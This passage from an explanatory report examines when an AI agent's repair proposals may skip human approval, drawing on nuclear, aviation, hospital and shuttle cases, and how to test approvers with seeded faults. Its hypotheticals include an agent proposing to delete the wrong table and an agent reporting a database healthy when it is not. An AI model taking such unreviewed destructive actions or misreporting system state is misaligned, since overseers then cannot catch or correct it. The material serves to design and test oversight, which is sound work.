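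Keeping a record need not delay the action. The NRC's 1982 proposal required plants to telephone before an emergency departure if time allowed, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses emergency authority to depart from an air traffic control clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, but has to write a report only if the regulator asks for one. A repair gate needs more than that, because a repair that runs without review may go unnoticed, whereas controllers can see an aircraft change course. The work-hour rule is a better model because it requires the plant to write down the circumstances, the work and period covered, and the grounds for both findings.

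### An urgent repair at $1,000 a minute

Suppose a damaged index stops the orders database on the company's busiest shopping day, when downtime costs $1,000 a minute, and the agent proposes a rebuild. A ten-minute review would cost $10,000 in downtime and $100 for the approver's time. By the earlier cost rule, the review would save an expected $1,400, so an exception looks justified and would save $8,700 on average. But if finding a supervisor took nine minutes, the added downtime would cost $9,000, more than the exception saves.

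This result doesn't depend much on the exact chance of harm, which would have to exceed 14% for the review to be worth the wait. But the calculation also favours exceptions in much less urgent cases. For an average repair, the review costs more than it saves once downtime costs more than $130 a minute, only slightly above the normal $100. A supervisor who relied on this calculation alone would grant exceptions on any fairly busy evening, which is one reason to require an emergency as well.

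Now suppose the database has stopped because its disk is full, and the agent proposes deleting a table that it describes as old logs. If it has chosen the wrong table, the company will lose data worth $2 million. With the same 2% chance of harm and the same detection rate, the review prevents an expected $28,000 in losses and still costs $10,100, so the company should require approval even on the busiest day of the year.

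That conclusion is easier to reverse. If the supervisor estimates the chance of harm at a third of its true value, about 0.67% instead of 2%, the expected saving from review appears to be about $9,300. Since this is less than $10,100, the supervisor grants an exception that costs the company $17,900 on average.

In the earlier example that split the company's requests into routine and riskier ones, 2% of all proposals were harmful, compared with 6% of proposed rebuilds, settings changes and deletions. Even a careful supervisor under no pressure could easily underestimate the risk of a deletion by a factor of three by applying the overall average.

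As a protection, the company could require a margin, allowing an exception only if waiting costs at least three times what the review is expected to save. The index rebuild would still qualify, because waiting costs $10,100, more than three times the $1,400 the review is expected to save. The deletion would not qualify, even with the mistaken estimate, because waiting would have to cost about $28,000, three times the expected saving of $9,300. For an average repair, the margin would raise the threshold for an exception from $130 a minute to $410.

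The calculation can also mislead when approvers miss most harmful proposals. If the company's approvers caught only 13.6% of them, the rate among the testers in Anthropic's experiment, reviewing the deletion would save about $5,400. An exception would then look justified, but only because the review was so weak, and the unreviewed deletion would still carry an expected loss of $40,000. The supervisor should look for a safer way to restore service instead of choosing between a weak review and no review.

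A reversible step may provide one. Suppose the company's website can collect orders in a temporary queue while the database is down. Switching it on takes three minutes, stops the losses, and is something a standing rule already allows. The approver can then review the repair without any downtime cost. These are the expected costs, including harmful repairs that get past the approver:

| Choice | Index rebuild ($100,000 loss if harmful) | Table deletion ($2 million loss if harmful) |
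|---|---|---|
| Run the repair at once under an exception | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Wait ten minutes for review | $10,700 | $22,100 |
| Switch on the queue, then review | $3,700 | $15,100 |

Queueing the orders costs less than either waiting or going ahead with the deletion, and its real advantage is probably larger than the table shows. With the orders safely in the queue, the approver could spend an hour checking what would be deleted, or an engineer could add storage so that nobody has to delete anything.

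For the rebuild, the exception still costs $1,700 less than the queue. Under the nuclear emergency rule, however, the company would use the queue, because it is a permitted action that gives adequate protection. This stricter answer seems right here, because the exception loses its advantage if the supervisor takes two minutes to decide or if the real chance of harm is above about 4.4%. The company would be giving up its check for a saving smaller than the likely error in its estimates.

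Before the outage, however, the company must build the queue, test it and write the standing rule that lets staff switch it on. If it has done none of this, the supervisor can only wait or go ahead unchecked. The queue also has risks that the table leaves out, such as selling goods that are out of stock.

### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

A company could write fixed rules for exceptions or let a supervisor judge each case. Lawyers face the same choice when drafting laws, and legal scholars including Louis Kaplow and Frederick Schauer have analysed it.

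The case for discretion is that nobody can foresee every situation. At Three Mile Island, the technical specifications prohibited an action that the accident made necessary. The NRC gave other examples in 1982. A routine equipment test might fall due during an emergency and distract the crew, or two accidents at once might call for conflicting procedures. Strict rules can also discourage necessary action, and the NRC described plants as "understandably reluctant" to act against their licences. Some maritime rules address this by stating that judgement still applies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of licensed individuals*, emergency instructions on certain US passenger vessels do not excuse licensed crew from using good judgement.

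Fixed rules can also be too permissive. If the database company allowed exceptions whenever downtime reached $1,000 a minute, the agent could delete the $2 million table without review. The person who wrote the rule may have been thinking only of rebuilds.

The argument against discretion is that people use it badly, especially under pressure. During an outage, everyone can see the harm caused by waiting, while harm from the repair is only a possibility. A supervisor whose bonus depends on uptime has a personal reason to call an outage an emergency. In research on overruling, most of the bail judges and hiring managers who departed from a recommendation made results worse.

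Specialists with written guidance can also be inconsistent. In May 1994, the NRC found inconsistencies in how its staff were granting enforcement discretion. The NRC's *Issue 180* reports that two reviews found the staff had generally followed their procedures and had sound technical reasons for their decisions, but that the guidance needed to be clearer. The NRC revised it in 1995. This is only mild evidence against discretion, because the inconsistency does not seem to have led to unsafe decisions. But these officials could consult risk analysts, which a supervisor working at 3 a.m. may not be able to do.

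The better choice depends on how often supervisors make mistakes and how much damage a bad rule does. Suppose the database company gets 20 urgent requests a year for exceptions, of which 15 resemble the rebuild and five resemble the deletion, and has no queue. Each exception for a rebuild gains $8,700 and each one for a deletion loses $17,900, compared with waiting for review:

| Policy | Yearly result |
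|---|---|
| Refuse every exception | $0 |
| Grant every exception | Gains $41,000 |
| Supervisor decides, wrongly allowing three of the five deletions | Gains $76,800 |
| Allow exceptions for rebuilds, never for deletions | Gains $130,500 |

Even a fairly poor supervisor does better than the two crudest policies. The more specific rule does best, beating the supervisor by $53,700 a year. But if following the rule in an unforeseen case is a mistake that costs more than that, discretion would have been better that year. For example, customers' private records might keep leaking from a table that the agent could delete at once, because the rule requires a review first.

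Exceptions can themselves follow rules. The nuclear emergency rule sets the conditions for an exception and who must approve it, without listing every emergency, and leaves the choice of action to the people at the plant. The guidance on enforcement discretion goes further. It lists eight points that every request must address and prohibits some uses of discretion. For instance, the NRC will not use it to let a plant run beyond a safety limit in its licence.

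Repeated exceptions can also become a standing rule. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the NRC exempted plants from some of its work-hour limits. Its June 2026 proposal would let plants use similar alternative limits for up to 60 days whenever a storm, a public health emergency or a failure of local infrastructure forces staff to stay on site. A plant that needed longer would have to request an exemption. The NRC presents this mainly as a way to reduce paperwork. Managers would also no longer have to improvise limits during a storm, but the alternative limits would have to suit emergencies that may be quite unlike a pandemic.

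Rules for exceptions leave a lot to judgement. When the NRC proposed its emergency rule, it acknowledged that the text gave little guidance on which situations would qualify or when to penalise a plant for getting it wrong. The current rule still depends on the words "reasonable" and "emergency". Detailed guidance can be inconsistent. The guidance on enforcement discretion gives two thresholds above which plants should justify their requests, five days in one place and 72 hours in another.

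A written rule combined with a narrow emergency clause seems best for the database company. The rule can settle foreseeable cases, such as by allowing exceptions for rebuilds above $410 a minute when there is no quick reversible step, and refusing them for deletions. The clause can cover the rest, perhaps by letting a named supervisor break the ban on unreviewed deletions if waiting would cause serious and continuing harm that no permitted step would stop. The leaking records would qualify, unless someone could take the table offline.

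Supervisors will use such a clause only if they trust the company to judge them fairly afterwards. In 1982, the NRC said it would review every emergency departure but would take enforcement action only if the plant's conduct was unreasonable in the circumstances. Commissioner Thomas Roberts also asked the agency to consider those circumstances carefully, according to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), the record of the vote on the proposal.

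The database company should likewise judge an exception by what the supervisor knew and could have checked at the time. A justified exception for a rebuild and an unjustified one for a deletion both have a 2% chance of causing harm. If the company looked only at results, it would punish a few supervisors for good decisions and learn nothing from most of the bad ones.

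## Limiting exceptions and stopping them from becoming routine

A justified exception can still lead to an accident if nobody ends it, or if supervisors treat it as a precedent for later requests. The supervisor who grants an exception therefore also has to decide how it will end.

### From permission to restored check

Suppose a damaged index stops the orders database on the busiest shopping day. The company's approval service has also failed, so the executor refuses every command. The supervisor decides that the rebuild cannot wait. The exception could then go through six steps:

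1. The supervisor states the scope, which is one rebuild of one named index on the live orders database.
2. An engineer puts a compensating measure in place, meaning a temporary safeguard that stands in for the missing review. In this case, the engineer takes a snapshot of the database.
3. The supervisor names one person as the owner, who has to close the exception. The owner can hand over that duty only to someone who accepts it by name.
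4. The permission expires after 30 minutes.
5. The owner restores the gate and tests it by sending a harmless command without approval, which the executor should refuse.
6. The next day, an approver who had no part in the decision carries out the review that the exception skipped.

The snapshot takes a minute, which costs $1,000 in downtime. If it cuts the loss from a harmful rebuild from $100,000 to $20,000, it saves an average of 0.02 × $80,000, or $1,600, so it is worth taking. A two-minute snapshot would not be, because it would cost $2,000.

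The expiry should block new commands but let a running one finish, because stopping a rebuild midway leaves the damaged index in place. Someone other than the supervisor should do the later review, because the supervisor has an interest in finding the exception justified. The reviewer should record whether they would have refused the repair. Over time, these answers help the company judge whether the skipped check is worth having.

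### Emergency access to computer systems

Many companies keep a "break-glass" login with broad powers that engineers use only in emergencies. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Typically, taking the password from its locked store immediately alerts security staff, and the system records every command the engineer runs. Afterwards, someone changes the password, and a colleague reads the record.

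Engineers can use the emergency login without prior approval, because the approver or the approval service may be unavailable. The company relies on the alert and the later review, which work only if emergencies are rare, because security staff will soon stop reading the alerts if engineers use the login every day.

Emergency access is often too broad, since one password may open every database when only one needs repair. A separate emergency login for each system would limit the damage from a mistake. The agent should have no access to these logins, because if an engineer has to type the rebuild command by hand, at least one person has looked at it.

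### Bypassing a safety instrument

Chemical plants and refineries have safety instrumented systems, which shut down part of the process when a reading becomes dangerous. A sensor might close a valve before a tank overflows. Technicians sometimes have to bypass the sensor to test or replace it, and it cannot close the valve while bypassed.

IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, allows a plant to keep running during a bypass only after a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last, according to the text of the standard quoted in a product document from Schneider Electric, which sells safety systems. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says of the time limit, "You cannot leave a device in bypass forever." The trade site Instrumentation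 Tools says good practice includes approval beforehand, a visible signal and tracking for every active bypass, and audits of how the plant uses bypasses.

The time limit matters because the risk grows with the length of the bypass. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years, on average, without its sensor. If technicians bypass the sensor for eight hours, the chance of an overflow in that time is about one in 11,000. If they forget to reconnect it for a year, the chance is about one in ten. The hazard analysis may have been correct for the eight hours the technicians requested, but it did not cover a year.

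A compensating measure can also stop working over time. An operator could watch the tank's level gauge during a short test, but people soon stop paying close attention to a display that rarely changes. For a bypass of several days, it would be safer to run the tank half full or connect a second sensor.

### Flying with a listed defect

Airlines routinely fly aircraft with broken equipment, but only if that equipment is on a minimum equipment list. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how these lists work in the United States. Each airline bases its list on a master list for the type of aircraft, and the regulator approves it. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but never more lenient. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must work before the aircraft takes off.

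The list also sets conditions for flying without an item. An aircraft with a broken landing light may be allowed to fly by day, and one with broken de-icing equipment may be allowed to fly where ice will not form. For some defects, a mechanic must secure the broken part first. The crew must be able to consult the list directly at any time before take-off.

Every listed defect has a repair deadline. For most items it is 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day of discovery, and others have their own interval. If the crew records a defect with a three-day deadline at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. After that, the aircraft may not fly until the defect is repaired.

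An airline may extend a 3-day or 10-day repair deadline once, by no more than the original period. It should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw this privilege from an airline that abuses it. Only the FAA can grant a further extension, or any extension of a 120-day deadline, so an airline cannot keep postponing a repair without outside approval.

Supervisors at the airline also have to review how many defects each aircraft has, why each repair is late, and when it will be done. The number matters because two defects that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The airline must also plan for the parts and staff it will need, since waiting for a spare part could make it miss the repair deadline.

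| Step | Emergency login | Instrument bypass | Aircraft defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ideally one system | One device | One listed item |
| Compensating measure | Immediate alert to security staff | Measures that a hazard analysis finds adequate | Conditions such as flying only by day |
| Owner | Engineer who took the password | Should be named for each bypass | Staff identified by job title |
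| Expiry | Usually hours | Stated maximum time | Usually 3, 10 or 120 days |
| Restoration | New password | Set procedure for removing the bypass | Repair |
| Later review | Colleague reads the commands | Audit of bypasses | Supervisors review open defects, and the FAA hears of extensions |

The aviation system is the most useful model for exceptions that last more than a few hours. At the database company, a supervisor could extend an exception once, and a manager from another department would have to approve any second extension.

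### The cabinet override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used the override function on an automated drug cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. She gave it to a 75-year-old patient, who died. The gate restricted a person rather than an AI agent, but the exception worked in much the same way.

The official record is CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which contains the findings of an unannounced federal inspection and the hospital's reply. Hospital policy required a pharmacist to review an order for a high-risk drug before anyone removed the drug from a cabinet, unless the delay would harm the patient. Nurses could use the override to skip that review without anyone's permission.

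There was no emergency. The patient was waiting for a scan and had asked for something to calm her. A doctor's order for the sedative Versed entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist verified it at 2:49, so the drug was available under the patient's name. But the cabinet searched by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam, so Vaught could not find it. She chose the override, which gave her access to many more drugs. While talking to a trainee, she typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which stops a patient's breathing. The cabinet recorded the withdrawal at 2:59.

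The scan could not start until a radioactive tracer had circulated for an hour, so Vaught had time to call the pharmacy.

Other safeguards failed or were missing. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap carried the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Versed comes as a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the vial but did not check the name again. The radiology department did not yet have bar-code scanners, which could have shown that the drug did not match the order. The department's nurses had declined to give the sedative because they thought the patient would need monitoring, but Vaught left after the injection. Staff called for emergency help at 3:29, half an hour after she had taken the vial.

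The evidence on how common overrides were comes from testimony. Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022) reports that Vaught told the state nursing board that caring for this patient had required at least 20 overrides in three days. She said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays caused by a new records system. She testified that nurses needed an override even to get a bag of fluids.

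Vaught had an obvious interest in describing overrides as routine, but a former Vanderbilt nurse who testified for the prosecution also said that all the hospital's nurses were experiencing delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get around them. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that the hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

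If 20 overrides per patient in three days was typical, a ward of 20 such patients would produce about 130 a day, too many for anyone to review individually. A nurse who used the override for bags of fluid would have little reason to pause before using it for something else.

### What the case shows about individual blame

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and treated the override as central to the charge. They also said she had overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect. She did not go to prison, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

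Vaught's override alone is weak evidence of recklessness if her colleagues used the override every day on the hospital's instructions. Her failure to read the label is stronger evidence of personal fault, because delays at the cabinet do not explain it. She accepted this, telling the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and had been distracted.

Vaught's fault does not excuse the hospital. A state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt bore "a heavy burden of responsibility", though the department did not discipline the hospital. Vanderbilt had put a drug that can kill within minutes on its override list, and nurses could find it by typing two letters. Changing either would probably have prevented the death, even if Vaught had been just as distracted.

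A similar mistake elsewhere suggests that Vaught was not unusually careless. Michigan Public reports that two years later another nurse used an override, searched by the first few letters, and mixed up Versed and verapamil, a heart drug. That patient survived. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US charity, argues in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* that such an error could happen anywhere because many hospitals have the same weaknesses.

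ECRI, another safety organisation, argues in *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* that prosecuting people for mistakes makes staff hide them and cannot deter unintended acts. The first point is plausible, and it matters for exceptions because later review depends on honest records. The second goes too far, because the threat of punishment might persuade someone to read a label, even though it cannot stop a slip of attention. This single case can't settle either question. It also can't show how dangerous the average override was, because nobody has reported how many overrides caused no harm.

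The hospital dismissed Vaught within about a week but took until March 2018 to remove vecuronium from the override list. When inspectors visited that November, a pharmacist showed them that typing "RO" still brought up rocuronium, another paralysing drug. The hospital then changed the search so that staff had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find these drugs. EBSCO reports that two manufacturers made similar changes. Omnicell added a five-letter search in 2020, which hospitals had to switch on, and BD made five letters standard in 2022.

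### How small risks add up

Even if every exception is low-risk, a year's worth of them may not be. If each one has the same chance q of causing a serious failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n exceptions is:

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

With a 0.5% chance for each exception, 100 exceptions a year give 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%:

| Exceptions a year | Chance of at least one serious failure |
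|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 92% |

A supervisor who judges requests one at a time sees only each exception's 0.5% chance of causing a serious failure. To keep the yearly chance of such a failure below 5%, the company can grant only about ten of these exceptions a year, so someone has to count them.

A high combined risk does not prove that any single exception was wrong. Under the written rule that worked best for the database company, supervisors granted 15 exceptions a year for index rebuilds, each with a 2% chance of harm. The chance of at least one harmful rebuild is therefore 26% a year, but the exceptions still save $130,500 on average after accounting for that harm. The combined risk matters most when a single failure would be a disaster that no savings could make up for.

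The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they share a cause, such as a faulty backup system, the chance of at least one failure is lower than 39%, but several may happen together. Exceptions open at the same time can also interact. For example, one might switch off the alarm that another relies on as its compensating measure. With ten open exceptions, somebody would have to check 45 pairs.

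A good record can mislead people about these risks. If each exception carries a 0.5% risk of serious failure, there is a 61% chance that 100 exceptions will pass without one. After a year with no serious failures, a supervisor might well conclude that the rule is too strict and grant 200 exceptions the next year.

Precedent can loosen the standard even if nobody decides to change it. The database company's rule allows a rebuild to skip review when downtime costs at least $410 a minute. Suppose a supervisor allows an exception at $369 because it is only 10% below the minimum, and the next supervisor treats $369 as the minimum and allows another 10%. After 11 such steps, the company is granting exceptions at $129 a minute, when it would be better to wait for the review. Supervisors can prevent this by comparing each request with the written rule rather than with the last exception.

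### Challenger, Columbia and Southall

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of gradual change the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed on an unusually cold morning. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, but engineers and managers had examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and continued the flights. In Vaughan's account, they were largely following NASA's procedures, and each decision to accept damage made the next one seem normal.

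The shuttle's record was poor evidence that the seals were safe. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. Even if each flight had a 12% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been about one in 20.

In 2003, insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights. The investigators considered the normalisation of deviance in both accidents, according to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

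By then, NASA had accumulated many waivers, which are formal decisions to fly despite a known departure from a requirement. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports 1,672 for critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger was lost. Those waivers form about 1.4 million possible pairs. The waivers in most pairs would have been unrelated, but nobody could have checked every pair.

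The count probably overstates the danger, because some of the waivers were out of date. NASA cleared these out after the accident. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, said the remaining ones would keep managers' attention on "our real problems". Out-of-date waivers are still harmful if they make the dangerous ones harder to find, so an expiry date is useful even for an exception nobody is using.

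Warwick, an aviation journalist, reports that the board also recommended giving control of waivers and technical requirements to an independent engineering authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member. Managers with a launch date to meet had been judging whether a flaw was serious enough to delay the launch.

Before the rail crash at Southall, in west London, on 19 September 1997, staff had switched off the passenger train's warning system because of a fault. The system was meant to alert the driver to signals ahead. A more advanced system that could have stopped the train automatically was not in use either. The driver passed the warning signals without slowing down, and the high-speed train from Swansea collided with an empty freight train. Seven people died and 147 went to hospital, according to The National Archives.

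The official inquiry called the driver's "unexplained inattention" the primary cause. But The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed* reports that the inquiry ranked failures by the train company and by Railtrack, which ran the track, "equally in their potency". According to doc.surf's *Southall rail crash*, the train company had not told Railtrack or the signaller that the warning system was off. The signaller had no reason to treat the train differently, so he or she set a route for the freight train across its path. If the signaller had known, keeping the track ahead clear could have compensated for the lack of a working warning system.

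Removing one of two safeguards may have no visible effect for a long time. Suppose a driver misses one warning signal in 1,000, and a warning system catches 99 out of 100 of those mistakes. With the system on, the driver passes one signal in 100,000 without reacting. Turning it off makes the journey 100 times more dangerous, but the driver still reacts to 999 signals out of 1,000.

### Doubts about the "normalisation of deviance"

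The phrase usefully describes how a standard can slip, but it explains accidents less convincingly. Almost every large organisation accepts some departures from its rules, and most never lead to disaster. After an accident, investigators trace the departures that preceded it, but nobody studies similar ones at organisations that had no accident. Airlines accept defects every day under their minimum equipment lists, so repeated acceptance cannot be dangerous in itself. The danger depends on whether someone analysed the risk, set conditions and enforced a deadline.

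Another objection is that the explanation can draw attention away from money and power. Warwick reports that NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, and that investigators found safety was losing out to cost and schedule. People who have stopped noticing a risk need someone to point it out, but managers who know about the risk and have a launch date to meet need someone with the authority to stop them. NASA may have had both problems, and an independent authority over waivers would help with either.

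The phrase is also easy to misuse, because "deviance" suggests that people were breaking rules, while Vaughan described people who mostly followed them. A company that takes the term to mean carelessness will look for people to punish and may overlook a procedure that lets staff approve the same flaw every month.

Some exceptions fail without gradually becoming routine. At Southall, not telling the signaller that the train's warning system was off would have been dangerous even if no train had run that way before.

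### When the rule is wrong

Repeated exceptions may mean that supervisors have become too lenient or that the rule requires a check that isn't worth making. To find out which, the company can use the later reviews, in which a second approver recorded whether they would have refused each repair. It also needs to know which repairs turned out to be harmful.

At the company's usual costs and detection rate, reviewing a class of repairs during an outage is worthwhile only if more than about 1.6% of them are harmful. Suppose the company has granted 100 exceptions for rebuilds of small indexes and none did any harm. This doesn't show that the harm rate is low enough to skip review, because a true rate of 3% would still produce 100 harmless rebuilds in a row about one time in 20. The company would need about 190 in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.6%. It could gather this evidence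 sooner by testing past rebuilds on copies of the database.

If the evidence shows that the check isn't worth the time and effort it takes, the company should change the rule openly. Whoever is responsible for the gate should write a standing rule that allows rebuilds below a stated size without approval, explain the reasons, and set a date to review it. Engineers then no longer have to describe routine work as an emergency, which makes real emergencies easier to notice.

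If the check is worth keeping, the supervisor should refuse the next request for an exception that does not meet the written conditions. The company should announce this in advance so that teams can prepare, for example by building the order queue. A genuine emergency would still qualify, since the aim is to stop routine use of exceptions.

Sometimes the check is worth having but too slow, as nurses described at Vanderbilt. If most exceptions happen at night because nobody is available to approve repairs, the company should add a night approver. Granting more exceptions would hide the shortage of approvers, and removing the check would let harmful repairs through.

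After the third exception of the same kind in three months, a company could require someone outside the supervisors' team to decide within a week whether to change the rule, speed up the check or keep the rule as it is. Supervisors could still grant a fourth exception in an emergency.

Vanderbilt eventually decided drug by drug what to keep on its override list. It removed vecuronium but kept rocuronium, because doctors may need a paralysing drug immediately to put a breathing tube into a patient. The hospital judged that the risk of delay outweighed the benefit of removing rocuronium, and committed to reassessing that choice every year.

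## Testing whether the gate works

A company can review exceptions to learn which checks it should not have skipped. Finding out whether the checks it does make are any good is harder, and requires detailed records and a test in which somebody already knows the right answer.

### What to record

Bilal and colleagues recommend logging acceptances, changes, refusals, overrides and emergency bypasses separately, because merging them can hide what approvers do. Suppose the database agent proposes a rebuild on the wrong database, and the approver corrects the name before allowing it. If the log counts this as an acceptance, the approver will appear to have missed the error. A request that expires unanswered should not count as a refusal either, since nobody judged it.

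An engineer can overrule the agent without refusing a proposal, for example by ordering a repair after the agent has reported that the database is healthy. The log should have a separate entry for this. For bypasses, it should separate exceptions that a supervisor granted from changes that somebody made without permission.

Each log entry should include when the request arrived, when the approver opened it and when they decided. Otherwise, time the request spent in the queue can be mistaken for time the approver spent considering it. Bilal and colleagues' minimum record also includes the version of the policy in force, the source of the evidence, every command with its output, and the executed change. They recommend a tamper-evident log, in which nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace.

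| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | How much work passes through the gate | Whether anyone examined it |
| Changes | That an approver dealt with the details | Whether the change made the repair safer |
| Refusals | How often approvers refuse sound repairs, if someone tries the refused ones on a copy | How many harmful repairs they allowed |
| Other overrulings | Where engineers and the agent disagree | Who was right |
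| Emergency bypasses | How often, and at what hours, work avoids the gate | Bypasses that nobody logged |
| Decision time | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether a fairly quick decision came from expertise or inattention |
| Outcome | Harm that somebody noticed | Harm that nobody traced to the repair |

Decision time alone doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed a request. An engineer who has rebuilt a hundred indexes may need only 20 seconds to see that the disk check never finished, while a colleague may spend the same time reading only the title. The company can tell them apart by giving each of them requests with known faults.

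Outcomes are the most valuable measure, but they tend to overstate the detection rate. Suppose approvers refuse 28 harmful repairs in a year and approve 12 others that cause damage somebody notices. The detection rate appears to be 28 out of 40, or 70%. If another 10 approved repairs did damage that nobody traced to them, the true rate is 28 out of 50, or 56%.

### Running a seeded-fault test

A seeded fault avoids this problem because the company knows in advance that the proposal is harmful. At the database company, a test could work like this:

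1. Managers tell approvers that tests will occur, who will see the results and how the company will use them, but not when the tests will happen.
2. An engineer who does not approve requests writes the faults, based on past harmful repairs. They should cover several kinds, such as an unfinished check, a wrong target and a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. A second engineer confirms that each would do harm and that the request contains enough evidence to reveal it.
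3. The executor holds a list of the seeded requests, which approvers cannot see, and never runs them, whatever the approver decides. Engineers try out this block on a copy of the database first.
4. A program places the faults among real requests at random times, including nights. They have the same layout and wording as the agent's other requests.
5. The company scores each decision by rules it wrote beforehand. Refusing the repair, correcting the fault or asking for the missing check all count as catches.
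6. The approver learns that it was a test immediately after deciding. Otherwise, engineers might spend the night trying to fix a disk that works.

The company also has to count wrong refusals, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every seeded fault. It can test refused real repairs on a copy of the system to see whether they would have worked. It can also add sound requests that closely resemble the faulty ones. An approver who refuses both a faulty request and its sound counterpart may be reacting to the type of repair and not to the fault.

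Bilal and colleagues use an invented test of a system that reverses bad network changes to show why the two scores must stay separate. Of 40 trial changes, 20 are faulty and 20 are healthy. The system reverses 18 of the faulty ones and two of the healthy ones, so it catches 90% of the faults and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. The combined figure, 20 reversals out of 40, doesn't show how well the system works, because a system that reversed ten faulty changes and ten healthy ones would have the same total.

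A seeded fault during a real outage would delay the repair, and each minute of delay would cost $100. Most tests should therefore be done among preventive repairs, with occasional drills that imitate an outage. This limits what the tests can show, because approvers may do worse at 3 a.m. with customers waiting than in any drill.

Preventive tests are cheap. Fifty would cost $5,000 in approvers' time, plus the work of writing the faults. If the company's actual detection rate were 13.6%, as it was among Anthropic's testers, the company would lose about $166,000 a month by reviewing every repair during an outage.

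### How many faults are enough

If approvers catch 14 of 20 seeded faults, the measured detection rate is 70%, but luck could easily have moved it by several faults in either direction. The Wilson interval, a common way to calculate the range of plausible true rates, is:

**(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here r is the share caught, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The results can then be compared with the 55% detection rate at which the company's gate breaks even during an outage:

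| Faults caught | Measured rate | 95% interval | Compared with 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% | Clearly below |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | Could be either side |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% | Just above |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% | Clearly above |

Testing a gate with 20 faults is enough to show that it is very poor, but not to confirm that it is fairly good. Twenty faults are also enough when the company needs the gate to catch only a small share of them. For preventive repairs, the gate breaks even at a 5% catch rate, so catching 14 of 20 is enough to show that it is worthwhile.

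The rate of wrong refusals also needs an interval. If approvers refuse two of 50 harmless twins, the measured rate is 4%, but the interval runs from 1% to 13%. If the rate among real repairs were 13%, wrong refusals would cost about $380 per request, which is more than the $300 that the gate gains at a detection rate of 70%.

The formula assumes that each result is independent. Showing one fault to five approvers who sit together doesn't provide five independent results, because the first may warn the others.

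Adding many seeded faults a month produces results sooner but can spoil the test, because approvers might become much more alert than they normally are. The company's 200 monthly requests include four harmful ones. Adding four seeded faults a month would raise the harmful share from 2% to about 4%, and collecting 50 results would take just over a year. Adding 20 a month would shorten that to about ten weeks, but one request in nine would then be harmful.

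For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session. The company's approvers would therefore probably catch a larger share of faulty requests on a training day when half the requests are faulty than in their normal work.

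### What airports have learned

Airports have run seeded-fault tests for years, using a method called threat image projection. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the security officer screening the bag should spot it. Under EU rules, officers who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

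One objection to testing with artificial faults is that they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers at a European airport rate 600 X-ray images with inserted threats. The officers considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat was oddly placed or because no attacker would hide it that way, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers at the airport normally detected 88% of the inserted threats, and the researchers conclude that this probably overstates how many real threats they would find.

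The same error could mislead the database company. Suppose a third of its seeded faults are so clumsy that approvers catch all of them. A score of 70% would then mean they caught only 55% of the realistic faults, which is the break-even rate.

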